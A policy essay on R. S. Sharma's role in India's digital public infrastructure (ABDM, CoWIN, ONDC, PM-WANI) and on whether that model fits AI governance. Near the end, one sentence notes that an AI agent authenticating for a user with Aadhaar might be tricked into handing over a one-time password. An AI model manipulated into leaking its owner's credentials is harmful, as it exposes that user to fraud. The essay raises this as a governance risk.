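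Sharma appears to have said little in public about the Act or the bills that preceded it. TRAI's recommendations are the closest thing to a statement of his position, but they are the regulator's and came before the first draft bill. In a long May 2025 interview about control of data, he called for a policy that would let patients share and sell their records, but did not mention the Act.

### A medical record under ABDM

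The Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission (ABDM) is India's programme for linking health records across hospitals, clinics and laboratories. The National Health Authority launched it nationally in September 2021, while Sharma was chief executive. One of its principles is that citizens own their health records.

Suppose a woman has a blood test at a hospital that has joined ABDM. At reception she scans a QR code with her phone, which sends the desk her details and her 14-digit health account number. The hospital stores the result on its own computers and links it to that number. ABDM's exchange records where the result is, but there is no central copy.

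A month later she sees a doctor at a second hospital, who asks the exchange for the result. A request appears in her health app, showing how long the doctor wants access. If she approves it, the first hospital releases the result to the second. She can revoke her consent later. This prevents further access, but the doctor will still know what he has already read.

The design gives her real control, but few patients use it. For *From Infrastructure to Impact*, Kommuru and Agarwal (2026) interviewed 15 people in government, health companies and other organisations and checked what they said against official data. By May 2026 ABDM had more than 880 million health accounts and 500,000 registered facilities, though many of the accounts were duplicates. Retrieval of records from another facility remained "extremely low", but they give no national figure for it. In Rajasthan, where hospitals open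 accounts automatically at the front desk, fewer than 20 percent of accounts are linked to an electronic health record.

Much of the difficulty is in getting consent. Patients often do not know that a request has arrived, and a doctor in a busy public hospital may have two to five minutes per patient. Where tests are free, it is quicker to order another one. Connecting older software can cost a mid-sized hospital 3 to 5 million rupees. The government has paid 20 rupees for each new account, which rewards enrolment whether or not anyone uses the account.

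Registration by QR code has done better. Uttar Pradesh alone has issued more than 22.7 million queue tokens this way, and a document from PIB, the government's press office, cites a study that found the method had significantly streamlined registration. But Kommuru and Agarwal heard that at some busy hospitals the crowd had moved to the specialists' desks.

Most of these results came after Sharma left in January 2023, but the voluntary design dates from his tenure. A patient who "owns" her records cannot make her clinic keep them digitally or make a hospital connect to the exchange. The National Health Authority cannot compel them either, because it is not a regulator. The DPDP Act gives her no right to portability.

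### Should patients sell their data?

Sharma proposes to address the adoption problem by paying people. Inshorts' *India's health data could drive innovation* (2025) summarised his remarks on 15 May 2025, from an interview in The Core's *How Blockchain Can Unify India's Health Data And Improve Research*. He said that patients' data was "locked up" in hospitals, and that ABDM already let them share it. He wanted to add a blockchain, a record of transactions that many parties hold and nobody can alter unnoticed.

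Under his proposal, the medical record could stay at the hospital. The hospital would compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and put only the hash on the blockchain. The patient would send a "consent token" to a doctor, or to a researcher who paid her. Aadhaar would show that the consent came from her. Without this check, he said, someone could consent in another person's name and that person would never find out.

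The interviewer referred to a recent Indian Express column in which Sharma discussed private hospitals, government hospitals and the small clinics whose consultations go unrecorded. This is probably the 9 April 2025 column that Vision IAS's *Giving people incentive to digitise medical data can help fill critical gaps* (2025) summarises without naming an author. It argues that American hospitals profit from anonymised records without paying patients, and that India should let citizens hold or sell their own records. According to a second summary, Vajiram & Ravi's *Reimagining Data Governance in India* (2025), a market would give clinics a reason to comply with ABDM and patients a reason to keep complete records.

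The point about incentives is the best part of the case, because a small clinic gains almost nothing from ABDM today. The blockchain adds much less. A hash can show that nobody has changed a blood test result since the hospital recorded it, but not that the result was right, and it does not help a patient whose clinic never recorded one. Sharma also said that with blockchain "you could simply anonymise the data". Blockchains do not anonymise data, so someone has to remove the identifying details first, and even then a 70-year-old man with a rare disease in a small town may be easy to recognise. TRAI warned of this risk in 2018, when Sharma was its chairman.

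The economist Reetika Khera (2026) objects to the data market itself, arguing that it would turn privacy into a right people can trade. She says the law should treat this market like those in organs or child labour, where some people sell only because they are desperate. A well-off patient could refuse an offer that a family in debt would have to accept. Applying TRAI's view that people should not be able to give up all rights over their data would limit this danger, but Sharma did not say whether patients who sold their data would keep any rights.

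Another question is who would profit most. The India Forum's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* reports that Britain's health service gave Google's DeepMind free access to 1.6 million patient records to develop a kidney-injury app, and that the company kept exclusive rights to the technology. Paying each patient a small sum would not change such terms.

In September 2025, The Core returned to the idea in *Could Being (a) Patient Actually Reward You?* (Ved, 2025), which quotes Sharma approvingly. The article is weak as independent support because Algorand, a blockchain company, was the partner for the series. Sharma now advises governments and global corporations on digital infrastructure, according to BowerGroupAsia's *Dr. R.S. Sharma*.

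### CoWIN

Sharma's largest health project, the CoWIN vaccination platform, gave people less choice over their data. He told Mookerji in *My challenge has been the scale in spearheading CoWIN* that he became involved around 10 January 2021, six days before the platform went live, so he deserves more credit for its expansion than for its original design.

By January 2022 India had vaccinated more than 900 million people at 327,000 centres, according to *India's fight against pandemic aided by successful CoWIN app* (Pant, 2022). Sharma described how the team managed this in an Indian Express column of 7 June 2022, which the government's MyGov republished as *The CoWIN story started with the pandemic* (2022). The byline gives only the author's posts, head of the National Health Authority and chairman of the vaccine administration group, both of which Sharma held. CoWIN began with about 200,000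 doses a day and had to prepare for a hundred times as many. More than 100 other apps connected to it for searches, bookings and certificates.

Modi offered CoWIN free to every country. Sharma reported that five had adopted its certificate service, which is only one component of the platform. TechNet-21 (2022), a network of immunisation professionals, puts the cost at 10 million dollars. Its account repeats Sharma's praise for the CoWIN team almost word for word, so it does not independently confirm that the software never delayed vaccination.

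When the government opened vaccination to adults under 45 in May 2021, they at first had to book online. Programmers wrote code that alerted users to free slots, and city residents booked appointments in rural areas before local people could. The Bastion's *The Story of CoWIN* quotes a woman who got her dose in Mysuru, where most of the people waiting had come from Bengaluru, about 160 kilometres away. On 2 June the Supreme Court warned that relying only on a digital portal would prevent universal immunisation, as Rohit Sharma recounts on the London School of Economics' blog.

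R. S. Sharma compared CoWIN to a crowded railway platform with very few trains, and he was right that software could not create vaccines. But when doses are scarce, the booking system determines who gets them, and CoWIN favoured people with smartphones and fast connections. In his column, Sharma pointed to walk-in registration, a helpline, 240,000 assisted service centres and accounts that could register six people on one phone number. These helped, especially once supplies improved. Pant reports that 73 percent of vaccination sessions took place in rural or hard-to-reach areas, although the travellers to Mysuru show that we can't tell who received the doses from where a session was held.

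CoWIN had no privacy policy for its first six months, until the Delhi High Court told the government to publish one. It also created about 130 million of the first ABDM health accounts without separate explicit consent, according to Kommuru and Agarwal. That probably happened while Sharma ran both programmes, and it is hard to reconcile with his view that patients should decide what happens to their data.

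In June 2021, hackers claimed to be selling the data of 150 million vaccinated Indians. The health ministry said the claim appeared to be fake, and Sharma replied that CoWIN did not collect some of the information the hackers were offering, such as people's locations. A year later he wrote in his column that the platform had "zero risk of personal data hacks".

In June 2023, five months after Sharma left office, a bot on the messaging app Telegram began returning names, dates of birth and identity document numbers to anyone who entered a vaccinated person's phone number. The health ministry called reports of a breach baseless. The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the bot used a database apparently filled with previously stolen data, and that CoWIN did not seem to have been directly breached. He did not say where the data had come from. Even if CoWIN's own servers were secure,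 Sharma could not promise "zero risk" for every app and official with access to the data.

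## Can India's open public platforms be a model for governing AI?

India's platforms are a good model for giving many organisations access to AI and for recording consent to the use of data, but a poor one for controlling what AI models do. Sharma has not argued either way, and he appears to have published no developed position on AI regulation. The proposals to extend digital public infrastructure (DPI) to AI come from other people, some of them his former colleagues.

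### What Sharma has said about AI

Sharma's most substantive public remark on AI is about electricity. He chairs the taskforce for the India Energy Stack, a planned set of shared digital systems for the power sector, according to pv magazine India's *Ministry of Power Convenes IES Taskforce to Review Foundational Documents*. On 24 September 2025, he told an energy conference in New Delhi that AI could provide accurate forecasts, which would make the grid more flexible and help it absorb renewable power. New Kerala's *Digital Public Infrastructure model can transform power sector* (2025) reports that he also recommended blockchain for trading electricity between households.

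Most of the speech was about India's power distribution companies, which each run their own software and so cannot easily exchange data. Sharma wanted common components and a common way of communicating, so that a household with four rooftop solar panels could sell its surplus electricity on the same system as NTPC, a large power producer. This would also help AI, since one forecasting tool could then use data from many companies. But forecasting is a narrow use of AI, and New Kerala does not report him saying who should be responsible for a wrong forecast.

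Sharma's 13-page *Response to TRAI Consultation Paper No. 07/2026* (May 2026) is about public Wi-Fi and mentions AI only as one source of rising demand for data. Organiser's *India's AI-DPI Synergy* (2025) praises his and Nilekani's work on Aadhaar, but its argument for building AI on the same foundations is the magazine's own.

### Open networks and dominant platforms

Sharma does have a well-developed argument about platforms, which he likes to explain through payments. Each Indian bank once had its own app, which worked only with that bank. UPI separated the app from the bank, so a customer can now use Google Pay or PhonePe with an account at almost any bank. He calls this "unbundling", and told the energy conference that ONDC, the shopping network he chaired for about three months in 2024, applies the same principle.

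Suppose a woman in Pune wants to buy rice from a local shop through ONDC.

1. She searches in a buyer app, which sends her request to the network in a standard format.
2. A gateway passes the request to seller apps, each of which represents many shops. They return products and prices.
3. She picks a shop. Her app asks the seller app for a final price, including delivery, which a third company may provide.
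4. She pays and confirms. The shop packs the rice, the courier collects it, and both report progress back to her app through the same open protocol.

On an ordinary marketplace, one company controls all of these steps. A shop that leaves because the fees are too high loses access to the marketplace's customers. On ONDC, the shop can switch to another seller app and the same buyers can still find it, which should limit what any one company can charge.

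The weak point is the buyer app, which still decides which shops appear first. Most shoppers may settle on one or two apps, because an open protocol lets people leave a dominant company without giving them a reason to. Those apps would then regain much of a marketplace's power. Use has become concentrated in this way on UPI, where PhonePe and Google Pay handle most payments even though the system is open to competitors. In 2020, the payments corporation announced a 30 percent cap on any one app's share, then repeatedly postponed it.

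Sharma's fullest statement of the argument is his 2026 response on PM-WANI, the public Wi-Fi scheme. TRAI had asked whether the scheme needed a central platform to sign users in and take payments. He said no, because a single platform would be a single point of failure, take a share of small shopkeepers' earnings, and raise their costs by restricting which devices they could use. He wanted a neutral agency, modelled on the National Payments Corporation of India, to set standards, test products against them, keep the register of providers and settle disputes. It would be a non-profit company owned by internet providers, hotspot companies and the government, with a majority of independent board members. A regulator would supervise it, and it could not compete with the businesses it served. He wanted the state to fund this kind of shared infrastructure, but not the services that run on it.

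He does not expect openness to happen voluntarily. In 2017 the mobile operators' association promised a million hotspots as an alternative to his scheme, and he says it never delivered them. He now wants the government to make internet providers broadcast a second, public network from every home router they supply, which he estimates would turn more than 45 million existing connections into hotspots.

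PM-WANI's record supports him on this. The telecom department had expected a small shop to pay 6,000 to 7,000 rupees a year for broadband. Prasanto K. Roy told ThePrint that operators often charged commercial rates instead, which raised costs almost a hundredfold. The shops would compete with the operators' own mobile data, so the operators had little reason to sell them bandwidth cheaply. TRAI did not cap the price at twice the household rate until 2025. The scheme's protocol was open from the start, but this was of little use while shops had to buy bandwidth from their competitors.

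### Proposals to extend DPI to AI

In the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, the IT ministry recommended integrating AI into India's digital public infrastructure, according to *DPI*, a critical article by the digital rights group SFLC.in. The ministry did not propose a separate AI law for the time being. A month later, the office of the government's principal scientific adviser published a white paper on shared AI infrastructure, which SFLC.in regards as restating the same ambition.

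There are three main parts to the wider proposal, and different people emphasise different ones.

**Computing power.** At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called for computing power to be shared as a public good, according to edited excerpts published as *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026). The government's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 104 billion rupees. It has secured more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, according to Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment*.

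**Data and models.** David Menezes of the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit that worked on India's DPI, wants public data platforms that any start-up or government department can build on. He told StratNewsGlobal, in *From Aadhaar to AI*, that the alternative is proprietary tools that a handful of companies control. The IndiaAI Mission has shortlisted 12 teams to build Indian foundation models, which are large, general models that developers adapt to particular tasks.

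**Rules built into software.** Vaishnaw also favours a "techno-legal" approach to AI's harms, in which engineers write legal requirements into the systems. For example, a consent manager's software can block the release of a bank record unless the customer has agreed.

Some of the strongest advocates worked on the earlier platforms. Pramod Varma, Aadhaar's chief architect, whom Sharma later brought in to help design PM-WANI, told the summit that India was uniquely placed to spread AI. He said that a decade of digital investment had brought a billion people into the formal system, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026). Shankar Maruwada, EkStep's co-founder, spoke in December 2025 of turning digital public infrastructure into "digital public intelligence", according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). French President Emmanuel Macron called the Indian model "truly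 revolutionary" at the summit and gave the example of AI services for 200 million farmers in their own dialects, according to Biometric Update's *Will India's success with population scale digital infrastructure translate to AI?*.

Officials also want to combine AI with the India Energy Stack, the project Sharma now leads. At the summit, Shashank Misra of the power ministry said a new international programme on AI for energy would extend the principle behind the Stack to other countries, according to pv magazine India's *ISA unveils global mission to help 120+ member countries* (2026). The article does not quote Sharma.

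These plans are at an early stage. Policy Circle, which supports public AI infrastructure, calls the chips and model teams "useful beginnings" but not yet proof of capability. Supporters also disagree about what India needs. Policy Circle says India's effort to build a frontier model is too thin, whereas Srinath Chakravarthy of the National Institute for Smart Government said at the December conference that India does not always need large general-purpose models.

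### How far the comparison holds

Sharma has not applied his platform argument to AI, but an example can test how well it fits. Suppose a farmer asks a voice assistant, in her own language, whether she qualifies for a subsidy. Aadhaar confirms who she is. A consent record shows that she let the assistant read her land record. If she qualifies, the money goes to her bank account through the payments corporation. Between the consent and the payment, an AI model has to interpret her question, read the record and produce an answer.

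DPI works well for the steps around the model. Common formats would let several companies offer competing assistants, and she could switch between them without losing access to her documents. The consent record would help an auditor find out who received her data. But it cannot show whether the model read the land record correctly, or what its developer did with the data afterwards.

The model's answer is also much harder to test than an identity check. When someone presents a fingerprint, there are two possible answers and one of them is correct. If 3,000 impostors try to authenticate as other people and all of them fail, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed:

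(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A system that let through 1 impostor in 1,000 would therefore have only a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The calculation holds only if the test resembles real use, which is hard to arrange even for fingerprints.

A tester could put 3,000 subsidy questions to the assistant and do the same calculation, as long as experts agreed on the right answers. But a good score on subsidies would be weak evidence of how well the assistant answers other questions the farmer might ask, such as about a pesticide, a loan or a pain in her chest. The developer may also update the model next month, and the tester would have to start again.

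This also limits the techno-legal approach. Software can easily enforce "no consent, no data" because it can check whether consent exists, but it cannot enforce "give sound advice" in the same way without a test for sound advice. A second AI model could check the first one's answers, but someone would have to test that model too.

Another difference is that people can use AI without going through any public system. A UPI payment has to pass through the payments corporation, so the corporation can refuse an app that breaks its rules. The farmer can open a foreign company's chatbot instead of the public assistant, and a developer can download a model and run it on his own computers. Public platforms can set conditions for the AI services that connect to them, which matters for welfare and banking, but they have no control over other AI services.

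Even a service that connects may depend on a model from abroad. The supplier could raise the model's price, change how it behaves or withdraw it, much as India's operators could make bandwidth too expensive for PM-WANI. Shared computing power and Indian models would reduce this dependence. Running a downloaded foreign model in India would also prevent the supplier from withdrawing it, although the developer would still have chosen how to train it.

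Sharma's neutral agency is probably the most useful idea to borrow. A body that allocates public GPUs or tests models for government use should not also sell models, for the reason he gives about Wi-Fi. His ownership plan fits AI less well. Shopkeepers and internet providers both lose customers if Wi-Fi standards are bad, so they have a reason to maintain them. AI developers who owned the body that tested their products would benefit from easy tests, at least until something went wrong, so the independent board and outside regulator he proposed would matter more for AI than for Wi-Fi.

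AI may also change the existing platforms. In September 2026 UIDAI's chairperson, Neelkanth Mishra, said that people may delegate authentication to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'*). Aadhaar already handles about 100 million authentications a day, and UIDAI is aiming for 250 to 300 million. Today, a matching fingerprint is fairly good evidence that the holder was present. If an agent authenticates for her, a bank also needs to know whether she authorised that particular transaction. Sharma knew to ignore the one-time passwords that strangers triggered in 2018, but an agent that can read its owner's messages might be tricked into passing one on. The stronger encryption Mishra mentioned would not prevent this, because the agent would be handing over the password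 itself.

### Accountability and public participation

Critics argue that India has not settled who is accountable for its existing platforms. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) point out in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* that no Indian statute defines DPI or sets out the safeguards such a system must have. India has nevertheless signed DPI agreements with at least 24 countries. If the government called an AI service "digital public infrastructure", that alone would not give the farmer a right to an explanation or an appeal.

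India does regulate the parts separately. Aadhaar has its own Act, and the DPDP Act covers personal data in general. But the DPDP Act still has no working Board to enforce it, and it covers how an organisation handles the farmer's data, not whether the advice she gets is good.

Open networks also make it harder to decide who is responsible. If the rice from the Pune shop arrives spoiled, the buyer app, the seller app, the shop and the courier can each blame another. Sharma faced this question over draft Wi-Fi rules that would make the companies that manage hotspots answerable for independent shopkeepers. He objected that the companies neither own nor supervise the shops, and preferred contracts and audits. Relying on these is reasonable for a tea stall selling internet access at 5 rupees a day. With the subsidy assistant, it could leave the farmer to work out who was at fault: the model's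 developer, the company that built the assistant or the department that supplied the records. She needs one organisation that must deal with her complaint, whatever the companies agree among themselves.

Critics also object that the public has little say in these systems. The News Minute's *Centring the ‘People’ in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)* (2026), published the week of the summit, calls for DPI that starts from people's needs instead of those of the state or private companies, and asks how many people actually use India Stack. Supporters do recognise the need for safeguards. At a summit panel, Hans Wijayasuriya listed inclusion, integrity and safeguards among governments' priorities, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But these principles do not give users a say in decisions, and neither does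 Sharma's plan for a Wi-Fi agency. Internet providers, hotspot companies and the government would share ownership of the agency, and he wants device makers on its board or advisory council, but he reserves no place for Wi-Fi users.

In July 2023, almost three years after Sharma left, TRAI took a more conventional approach and recommended an independent statutory regulator, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, advised by a body of outside stakeholders (TRAI, 2023). The regulator would sort uses of AI by risk, and high-risk uses that directly affect people would carry legally binding obligations. TRAI did this work under Sharma's successor, P. D. Vaghela, and there is no evidence that Sharma endorsed it. The plan addresses the part of the farmer's case that DPI does not, because a regulator could hold a named organisation responsible for the assistant's answers. The government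 has not adopted the plan.
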